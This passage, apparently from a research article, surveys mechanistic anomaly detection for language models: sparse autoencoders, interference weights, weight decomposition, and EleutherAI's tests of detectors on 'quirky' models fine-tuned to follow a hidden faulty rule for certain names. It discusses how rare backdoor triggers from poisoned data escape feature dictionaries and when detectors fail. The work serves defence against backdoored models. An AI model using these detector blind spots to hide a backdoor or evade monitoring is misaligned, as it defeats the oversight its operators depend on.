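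### Detecting a signal without locating it

Statisticians have studied a similar gap between establishing that a signal exists and finding where it is. The example layer shows a version of this gap. Suppose an operator has a group of inputs that all contain the special feature, but doesn't know the feature's direction. Averaging the inputs' activations shrinks the interference, which differs from one input to the next, but leaves the special feature unchanged. With 14 inputs, the average is about three standard deviations further from the trusted average than expected by chance. But the direction of that average has a cosine of only about 0.35 with the feature's true direction. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes about 900 inputs.

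In practice, the special inputs would be mixed with normal ones. If they made up 1 per cent of a batch, the operator would need about 140,000 inputs to reach the same three standard deviations, and the data would have to be unchanged in every other way. This approach helps only in the offline setting, where the detector can process many new inputs together.

The classic results concern a long list of noisy measurements, a few of which are shifted upwards. In *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, David Donoho and Jiashun Jin (2004) assumed n measurements with a standard deviation of 1. A fraction n^(−β) of them are shifted by √(2r ln n), where β sets how rare the shifts are and r how large they are. When β = 0.6 and n is large enough, a test can reliably detect that some measurements are shifted if r exceeds 0.1. Reliably identifying which ones are shifted requires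 r above 0.6, which means shifts about 2.4 times as large.

Their method compares the number of measurements above each possible threshold with the number expected by chance. Suppose there are a million measurements and 400 of them are shifted by 2.5. Without any shifts, about 233 would exceed a threshold of 3.5, with a standard deviation of 15. With the shifts, about 296 do, which is more than four standard deviations higher. So some measurements are clearly shifted, but nearly four-fifths of those above the threshold are ordinary noise, and most of the shifted ones are below it.

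This supports Greenblatt's claim that detecting an atypical feature can be easier than identifying it. But the analogy is limited because Donoho and Jin's statistician already has the right list of measurements. If each measurement is the reading for one feature, that means having the dictionary. If an unknown rotation mixed the million measurements together, the statistician could no longer detect the shifts by counting values above a threshold and would have to rely on the sum of the squared measurements. The same 400 shifts would then move that sum by only about 1.8 standard deviations. Detecting an anomaly would still be easier than locating it, but much of that advantage depends on knowing which directions to measure.

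### Harmless features that the trusted set lacks

Even a detector that perfectly identified atypical events could raise too many alarms. Olah expected language models to have an enormous number of very rare features, such as ones for particular people, restaurants and street intersections. He guessed that many occur in fewer than one in 10 million tokens.

Suppose a model has a million harmless features, each of which occurs independently in one in 10 million tokens. Together they occur about once every ten tokens. A trusted set of a million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of lacking any given feature. About 9 per cent of new tokens would therefore contain a harmless feature absent from the trusted set, and a detector that flagged every unfamiliar feature would flag those tokens.

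Xu's estimate of one false alarm in a million is for a detector that flags only inputs that look stranger than everything in the trusted set, so it doesn't apply here. Such a detector would avoid most of these alarms, but it would also miss a harmful feature that looked no stranger than a new restaurant. To tell the two apart, the detector needs information about what the unfamiliar feature does, such as whether it changes the output the operator cares about. ARC's rule uses this information because it is based on the reasons behind one chosen behaviour. A feature for a new restaurant usually wouldn't affect whether the diamond appears in the vault.

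A trusted set that is too narrow creates another problem. In a separate discussion of causal scrubbing, Olah recalled studying how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic problems. He soon found interesting patterns, but they did not hold across the full range of training text, where the components he had identified also did other things, which were often their main function. He suspected that superposition was responsible. Such an explanation misleads someone trying to understand the model. It would also cause false alarms in a detector that flags inputs when the explanation fails, because it would fail on harmless inputs too.

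A larger and broader trusted set would reduce both kinds of false alarm. In the example, using 100 million trusted tokens instead of a million reduces the share of new tokens with an unfamiliar feature from 9 per cent to about 5 in a million. But someone would have to check that the model behaved well, and for the right reasons, on a hundred times as much text.

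## Attempts to separate the features of real models

A complete dictionary of features would make detection much easier, though detection may not require one. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tried to build such dictionaries with sparse autoencoders, which have found millions of recognisable directions in large models but nothing close to a complete list. Newer work splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. This aims more directly at what a detector needs, but so far it has handled only small models and single matrices from larger ones.

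### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers often call the entries of this list latents, because they may not match the features that the model itself uses. The encoder computes a strength for each latent i from the activation x:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector c:

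x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the average loss over millions or billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using many latents or large strengths, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term requires labels for the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

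Suppose that training on the pentagon has produced five latents of length 1 that point to the five corners, and has set c to zero. Let the encoder multiply each reading by 1.45 and subtract 0.45. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, its reading of 1.00 becomes a strength of 1.00. The neighbours' readings of 0.31 become zero, and the ReLU sets the far corners' negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is exact.

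If features 1 and 3 are both active, feature 2 has the highest reading, at 0.62. The encoder gives feature 2 a strength of 0.45 and every other feature a strength of zero. This explanation is wrong, but it has a lower loss than the correct one. The table compares several explanations, with λ set to 0.1.

| Active features | Explanation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1 at 1.00 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
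| 1 | Features 2 and 5 at 1.62 each | 0 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| 1 and 3 | Features 1 and 3 at 1.00 each | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 and 3 | Feature 2 at 0.45 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.074 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the penalty is lower for the true explanation. When features 1 and 3 are active together, it is lower for a false one, so more training would not correct the mistake. The mistake has little effect on average because the two features rarely occur together, but a rare combination may be exactly what a detector should catch.

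The penalty also makes the strengths too low. For a single latent that should have a strength of 1, the loss is lowest at 0.95. Templeton and colleagues believed that this effect significantly harms sparse autoencoders. Some later designs avoid it by fixing the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths.

The encoder is also fairly weak, because it computes each latent's strength separately. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map can read back every combination of k active features only if the layer's width is nearly proportional to k². A method that searches for the best combination needs only a width roughly proportional to k. For 100 active features, the linear map needs roughly 10,000 dimensions, while the search needs a multiple of 100. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) nevertheless preferred the weak encoder, because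 it runs quickly on very large data sets and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot read.

### From one layer to a production model

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks without superposition, but gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons responded to unrelated things.

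In their example, a single on-or-off neuron helps predict the next word, and the text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can predict the word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features.

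Finding the overlapping directions after training worked much better. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported training sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas many latents responded to a single recognisable subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. That month, Olah said that superposition, which he had recently considered the field's hardest problem, had become mainly a matter of engineering.

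In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues successfully applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some latents responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception or to backdoors in computer code. The team warned against reading much into these, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

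The dictionaries in the same paper were incomplete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. The team thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contained. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

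It was also unclear what a full list of features would contain. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. If latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow, a longer list doesn't necessarily mean researchers have found more of the model's own features.

### Rare features and unexplained remainders

Templeton and colleagues looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a dictionary included a concept depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the text. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N latents in use had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in N tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were active in their sample, so even this dictionary would probably miss most concepts that occurred much less than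 once in 12 million tokens.

Backdoor triggers can be far rarer than that. If each of the roughly 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack contains the trigger once and the training set has 250 billion tokens, the trigger occurs once in a billion tokens. A dictionary would then need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including it. This assumes that the autoencoder is trained on the poisoned text, which is impossible for someone who has only clean data.

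More common features can also be missing if the autoencoder is trained on the wrong kind of text. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good latents for refusing a harmful request, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had them.

Tests with artificial data suggest that scale is not the only problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They set each autoencoder's total number of latents and number of active latents to match the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered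 features were among the most common.

When every feature was equally common, the best sparse autoencoder design recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other designs still failed. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports no full success in 200 training runs on artificial data in which some features tended to occur together. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the closest latent to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and far too many latents were active at once.

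Researchers can't check real models this way because nobody knows their true features. They instead test whether people or other models can describe the latents, and whether editing a latent has the expected effect. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions did about as well. They scored 0.87 for how easily a model could describe the latents, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

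This makes high scores on the usual tests weak evidence that a dictionary is accurate, but it doesn't mean that trained latents are meaningless. In one restricted version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction could still have a cosine of up to about 0.6 with a real feature, which is far above chance in a layer with more than 2,000 dimensions.

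The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can be important to the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also cite evidence that much of the error is predictable from the activation, so it isn't just random noise. Training a dictionary on a narrower domain is a partial remedy. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on medical text left a smaller remainder on such text than general-purpose ones did, and that this remainder contained less simple structure. A detector with a narrow task could also use a narrow dictionary, but it would then have less information about everything else.

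An incomplete dictionary could still help a detector. In the example layer with 1,000 dimensions and 100 active features, a special feature with an unknown direction shifted the squared Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose a dictionary explains 65 per cent of the variance, and subtracting its reconstruction leaves the special feature intact and the remaining noise evenly spread. The noise variance in each direction then falls from 0.1 to 0.035, and the shift rises to 0.6 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. The dictionary would have to explain about 93 per cent of the variance to produce a shift of three standard deviations.

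The assumption that the special feature stays intact is optimistic. If nearly random directions can reconstruct activations almost as well as trained ones, a dictionary may also reconstruct much of a feature it doesn't contain, and the detector would then find nothing unusual in the remainder. A useful dictionary has to reconstruct ordinary activations well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the standard tests don't measure this.

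Results on practical tasks are mixed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a single latent that identified grammatical sentences more accurately than a data set's official labels, but say that dictionaries more often lack a small group of latents for the concept someone needs. Shi and colleagues conclude that latents are useful for detecting and changing behaviour in particular settings, and Johnston and colleagues have tried them as inputs to anomaly detectors. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues say the usefulness of interpretability for safety is still debated. They call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested", and ask whether methods that ignore the model's internals would work just as well.

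### Active features and active mechanisms

Sharkey and colleagues argue in their survey that even if all these problems were solved, a perfect list of the features active on every input would not be enough for a detector, because the mechanisms are in the weights. They conclude that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly requires progress in decomposing networks, because a detector can't identify an unusual mechanism without a way to tell what counts as a single mechanism.

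A backdoor can compute "A and B" from two familiar features. The weights that combine these features have no effect on trusted inputs but a large effect on an input that triggers the backdoor, so a detector's list of active mechanisms would contain a new entry.

In 2023, Olah treated getting a full account of the features as the main obstacle. According to the survey, such an account would not be enough, and detection would depend on a different kind of decomposition that researchers had barely begun. But the survey makes this point in one short paragraph, without an experiment. It doesn't show that a detector must separate the mechanisms explicitly, and a reliable detector that used raw activations would be a counterexample to that claim.

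### Interference weights

Superposition makes it difficult to identify a model's mechanisms by working out how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Olah and colleagues showed in their 2025 note on interference weights that this is difficult even with a perfect dictionary for both layers.

The analysis starts from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The matrix U = WᵀW contains the effective weight from every input feature to every output feature. Since the network's task is to copy each feature, U should ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When five features are arranged as a pentagon, U also has weights of 0.31 between neighbouring features and −0.81 between non-neighbouring ones. These 20 off-diagonal weights, out of 25 in total, are called interference weights because they exist only where feature directions overlap.

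In the note's first experiment, 100 features shared 20 dimensions, and each was active 2 per cent of the time. U has 10,000 entries, but only 100 of them do the copying. If all 100 directions have length 1, the squares of the other 9,900 entries must sum to at least 400, by the same bound that gives 7.5 for the pentagon. The root-mean-square size of those entries is therefore at least 0.2, however the network arranges its features.

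Olah and colleagues considered two ways to define interference. The first compares each weight with the one the network would ideally have if it didn't need to compress its features. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it noticeably raises the loss, and is an interference weight otherwise. They also trained a second network from different random starting values. The real weights were similar in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated.

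In this experiment, one could find most of the real weights by picking the largest. This method works less well in language models. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) had real weights and interference weights of similar sizes.

To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues built a second toy network that computed ReLU(Ax + v) instead of only copying its input, where A is a matrix of random connections between features and v is a constant. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions and arranged the possible connections in eight separate blocks. About a tenth of the connections in each block were present, giving about 200 intended connections among 16,384 pairs of features. In the trained network, real weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so a simple cut-off could no longer separate them.

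Both definitions can separate them in principle, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic was already training dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and the team feared that it would eventually need billions. Two layers with a billion features each would have 10¹⁸ possible connections between them. The team therefore tried substitutes that take less computation, such as how often a weight has an effect and how large that effect is on average. These showed promise for finding the weights that mattered most to the toy network's performance, but less for finding every real weight.

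Interference weights cause much less trouble on a single input, because a weight from an inactive feature has no effect. Two layers with 12 million features each have 144 trillion possible connections between them, any of which may matter on some input. If only 300 features are active in each layer on a given input, there are 90,000 connections to examine.

A detector can't avoid the larger problem, because it compares each input with the whole trusted set. A detector that treats every interference weight as a mechanism will constantly find new combinations, but one that ignores these weights may miss an input whose effect depends on them. Interference weights do affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

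Olah and colleagues thought that safety researchers could probably ignore interference weights, since training doesn't favour them and they don't serve the model's purposes. But they were not fully convinced, and suggested that the question may determine whether anyone can analyse a whole model mechanistically. They asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Its evidence comes from very small networks, although the basic problem follows from the geometry of superposition.

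### Splitting the weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. Parameter decomposition methods do this by trying to write a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are necessary on any given input. In the first version, each component was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the components smaller by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads the activation x along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u, so its output is u(v · x). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that act on features in superposition.

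Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete, though small, language model. Their method, VPD, trains the decomposition as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder, which together equal the original matrix exactly.
2. For each token, use another network to predict how important each subcomponent is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
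3. Weaken the unimportant subcomponents, either by random amounts or by amounts chosen to do the most damage, and measure how much the model's predictions change.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance predictions to keep this change small while making as few subcomponents important as possible.

The damaging choices in step 3 rule out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Such a decomposition has a separate component for every training example, which reproduces the model's output on that example and is switched off otherwise. It has no connection to how the model works. It would pass if the test always removed all the unimportant components completely, but it fails when some of them stay partly on and corrupt the output. ARC's worst-case rule needs similar protection against arbitrary groupings of cases.

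The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices and found about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of them were important for any one token. Making more subcomponents available did not increase the number in use, whereas the comparison methods, which split activations, kept producing more latents. This suggests that the number in use reflects something about the model and not just a choice by the researchers.

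Many subcomponents had recognisable roles. After "< u , v", for example, the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents that seemed responsible lowered the probability to 0.046, and the model favoured other closing symbols instead.

The decomposition is still incomplete. The table shows the model's loss when the researchers kept different parts of it, and the fraction of the original training that the full model needed to reach the same loss.

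| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents, with the unimportant ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Deliberate attacks did more damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents, a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, but a 160-step search made them almost unrelated to the original ones. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because an attacker can combine many small interference effects that hardly ever matter in practice. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough.

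What counts as one mechanism is also debatable. Olah and colleagues give the example of a model that has to double two features and stores them in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that one weight of 2 doubles both. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents similarly took part in two unrelated computations, one when their input was positive and the other when it was negative. They penalized frequently used subcomponents to encourage the method to separate such cases.

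Splitting weights has an advantage over splitting activations for a detector, because a backdoor's weights are always in the model, even if its trigger never appears in the data used to build an activation dictionary. The subcomponents and the remainder add up to the original weights, so together they must contain the backdoor. If it is in the remainder, a detector could run each input with and without the remainder and flag large changes in the output. Removing the remainder raises the average loss by only 0.01, so most ordinary inputs might not be flagged. Bushnaq and colleagues did not test this use of the method. This detector could fail because training also keeps the remainder small, which may push parts of the backdoor into ordinary subcomponents.

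The largest models that researchers have tried to decompose in this way have a few billion parameters, and they have split only one matrix at a time in these models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split one matrix from Gemma-2-2B and one from Qwen-3-8B. They also split all 72 matrices of the much older and smaller GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Their method learns a dictionary of activation features at the same time as the weight components and pairs each component with one feature, so that the component is on only when the feature is active. It trains each component to reproduce the output of its own matrix, without tracing the effect through the rest of the model.

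To test whether the components had clear meanings, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

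VPD did no better than guessing on Gemma and hardly better on Qwen, which suggests it doesn't yet scale, at least in the form Cao and colleagues used. Their own components were also more useful for editing. On Qwen, removing the components most relevant to a chosen feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones, but the change in the chosen feature was still only about 5 per cent as large as the change in other features.

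These components meet a weaker standard than VPD's. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because it didn't reliably improve their results. A component can therefore have a clear meaning without being a separate mechanism. Pairing components with activation features also brings back the problem of rare features, since a mechanism that ordinary text never uses would probably not get its own component.

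## Detectors tested on language models with planted quirks

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested anomaly detectors on language models that it had trained to answer questions in two ways. Several detectors that used raw activations distinguished the two ways of answering almost perfectly on arithmetic, but none worked on every task. Replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's latents made little difference.

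### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions. They fine-tuned eight models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly for Alice and to follow a faulty rule for Bob.

On addition problems, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 21 + 14 = 45. He places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive, which is right for Tokyo and wrong for Sydney. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

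Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set. For each layer, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the answer from the activations. They combined the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer and scored new inputs by Mahalanobis distance. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

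The five kinds of probe that learn from labelled answers had an average AUROC of 0.94. Detection was weakest on the three sets about capital cities, authors and science questions (SciQ), where the models' behaviour changed little with the name. It was close to perfect on nearly all the others.

Mallen and colleagues also found that probes on the middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's. The faulty rule therefore doesn't seem to fully replace the normal processing, so a detector may have to pick up a fairly small addition to it.

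### More names

Some of this success may have come from the names. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so the trusted activations hardly varied along the directions that represent the name, and the Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to changes along such directions. A detector could have caught every anomaly just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice, which is ordinary rather than mechanistic anomaly detection.

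EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names. The test set uses the other twelve and twelve Bob-like names. None of the test names appear in the trusted set, so the detector can't identify the Bob-like ones by unfamiliarity alone.

The team expected the 2023 method to work well despite the extra names, because a good probe should ignore them, but EleutherAI found that it did significantly worse. Johnston and colleagues found similar results with the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The extra names made detection harder, or no easier, on every data set they compared except modular addition (addition that wraps around after a fixed number).

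The new names don't remove the problem completely, because the model still has to work out which group a name belongs to, and a detector might respond to that instead of the faulty rule. On the modular addition task, one of the two models in the 2025 study, Mistral 7B, never properly learned to answer differently for the two groups, yet the study's best detector separated them perfectly. The detector had probably detected the type of name, since the model's behaviour differed so little between the groups.

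### The 2025 study

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B on questions of every difficulty with names from both groups. They kept the version of each model with the lowest error on held-out questions. The models usually learned to answer correctly first and learned Bob's rule later.

As in 2023, the trusted set came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test set from the hardest quarter. In two data sets, this caused an extreme, unintended shift in the correct answers. In SciQ, more than 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, and more than 99 per cent were "false" in the test set. The questions about whether a city has a large population had a similar problem, because the hard ones concern small cities.

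The detectors used several kinds of input:

- **Activations** came directly from the model's layers.
- **Attribution** estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. One could replace a head's activation a with its average ā, run the model again, and see how the gap g between its scores for "yes" and "no" changes. Attribution patching avoids the extra run by approximating the change as (ā − a) · ∂g/∂a, which gives one number per head.
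- **Probe shift** estimates how much similar replacements would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.
- **Sparse autoencoder latents** came from autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, before fine-tuning.

In the online setting, where the detector has only the trusted set, the main anomaly scores were the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how densely trusted examples surround a new point with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. It can therefore handle a trusted set that forms several clusters, where distance from a single average is a poor measure of how unusual a point is.

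"Quantum entropy" was the best anomaly score in the offline setting, where the detector is also given the unlabelled test inputs. It rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then finds the directions in which the test inputs vary more. An input scores higher the farther it lies from the trusted average, and distance along the direction of greatest excess variation counts extra. This suits the quirky models because Bob always uses the same rule, which may shift the activations on all his examples in the same direction.

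The table shows the average AUROC over all data sets, after combining the scores from different layers.

| Input | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
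| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder latents | Number of latents never active on trusted data | not tested | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder latents | Mahalanobis distance, treating latents as independent | not tested | 0.729 |

Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions scored 0.642, and measuring how easily rephrasing the prompt changed the answer scored 0.506, no better than chance.

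### What the averages hide

Mistral's 0.936 is an average over nine data sets. The detector scored 1.000 on six of them, 0.975 on sentiment, 0.814 on natural language inference (NLI, judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another) and 0.637 on SciQ.

Llama's 0.791 is an average over ten data sets. On three of them, SciQ, NLI and hemispheres, the model had not learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to detect. Leaving these out raises the average to 0.90. Llama did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, but the detector still scored only 0.538 and 0.789 on them, compared with 1.000 and 0.975 for Mistral.

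EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes this result as discouraging because it suggests that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. The team gave the work a lower priority afterwards. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They compared only two models, so they couldn't tell whether detection gets harder as models improve.

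Quantum entropy still scored 0.926 on Mistral when Alice and Bob would give the same answer, compared with 0.964 when they would disagree, so its success did not depend only on spotting wrong answers. A check on outputs could not have distinguished Alice from Bob when they agreed, but a detector that recognised the type of name could have.

Attribution seems better suited to mechanistic anomaly detection because it measures what affects the answer. On NLI, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 on Mistral's attributions but only 0.513 on its activations. However, EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat methods that used only activations. Simple combinations of the two didn't help either.

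One reason may be that these attributions covered only attention heads. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and swapped activations between them. On several data sets, a connection between the last two blocks of neurons in Mistral appeared to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. Scores for attention heads can't reveal this connection. But the experiment needed prompts already known to be Bob's, which a detector doesn't have.

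### Sparse autoencoder latents and raw activations

EleutherAI had hoped that anomalies would be easier to detect once an autoencoder had separated the features. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner and colleagues proposed using the same comparison to test autoencoders, by running a simple detector on both the activations and the latents and seeing how much the latents improve it.

They didn't improve it on Llama. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations with the number of latents active on a new input but never on the trusted set.

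| Data set | Raw activations | New latents |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.454 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.481 |
| NLI (quirk not learned) | 0.532 | 0.496 |
| Hemispheres (quirk not learned) | 0.517 | 0.501 |
| SciQ (quirk not learned) | 0.365 | 0.455 |

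The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across data sets and layers. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions was only 0.60. The latents seem to have given the detector much the same information as the activations, whereas the attributions gave it partly different information.

This is weak evidence about whether separating features helps. Detectors using raw activations already did almost as well as possible on arithmetic. Of the data sets where they failed, only sentiment and population had a learned quirk to detect, so the comparison depends mainly on those two.

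The choice of dictionary is a bigger problem, because the autoencoders were trained on activations from the original Llama, before it was fine-tuned on Bob's rules. If fine-tuning created a new direction for "answer as Bob would", the dictionary would probably not contain it. It might have shown up in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, but neither score used that part. An operator with a batch of unlabelled inputs could also train a dictionary on the trusted and new inputs together, then check which latents are active only on the new ones.

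Both scores also ignore combinations of latents. Counting new latents can't detect two familiar latents that are active together for the first time, and treating latents as independent discards their correlations. If Llama computes both Alice's answer and Bob's on every prompt and chooses between them at the end, as EleutherAI thought possible, the same latents might be active in both cases and differ only in how they affect the output. Counting new latents may also flag harmless prompts, because a hard question with a new Alice-like name may activate latents that were not active in the trusted set.

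Other researchers have used latents to detect unusual inputs. The method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) averages each layer's latents over a text, discards those that are active too often to be informative, keeps the strongest of the rest, and tracks how the selection changes from layer to layer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses latents to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution. But both methods aim to detect unfamiliar material, so success wouldn't show that they can distinguish a hard question from a faulty rule.

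### How far apart the two modes are

The best predictor of success was how far apart the model's activations were for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. EleutherAI measured this in each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where each μ is the average activation for one group and the total variance is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception, possibly because of its extreme shift in answers. Llama's two groups were generally closer together than Mistral's.

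We can check these thresholds with the formula from the thousand-dimensional example. A feature whose reading is z standard deviations above the noise shifts the squared Mahalanobis distance by z²/√(2d) standard deviations. Layers in both models have d = 4,096 dimensions. If the activations varied equally in all of them, z² would be 4,096 × S.

| S | Distance between groups along the line joining them | Shift in the squared Mahalanobis distance | AUROC |
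|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.4 standard deviations | 0.45 standard deviations | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 20 standard deviations | 4.5 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

This simple model predicts that detection will fail or succeed at about the same values of S as in EleutherAI's results. The agreement may be partly luck, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. EleutherAI found three cases in which detection worked fairly well despite a low S, and a direction in which activations vary little could explain them.

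The calculation also shows that someone who knew the right direction could separate the groups almost perfectly at S = 0.01, so a low S doesn't mean the network confuses Alice with Bob. If Olah's argument is right, a detector without this knowledge will fail when a special case shares its dimensions with ordinary features. But the detector could also fail if Bob's rule used ordinary features that already vary in the trusted data. A low S is consistent with both explanations, because S compares the distance between the groups with the total variance rather than the variance along the line between them.

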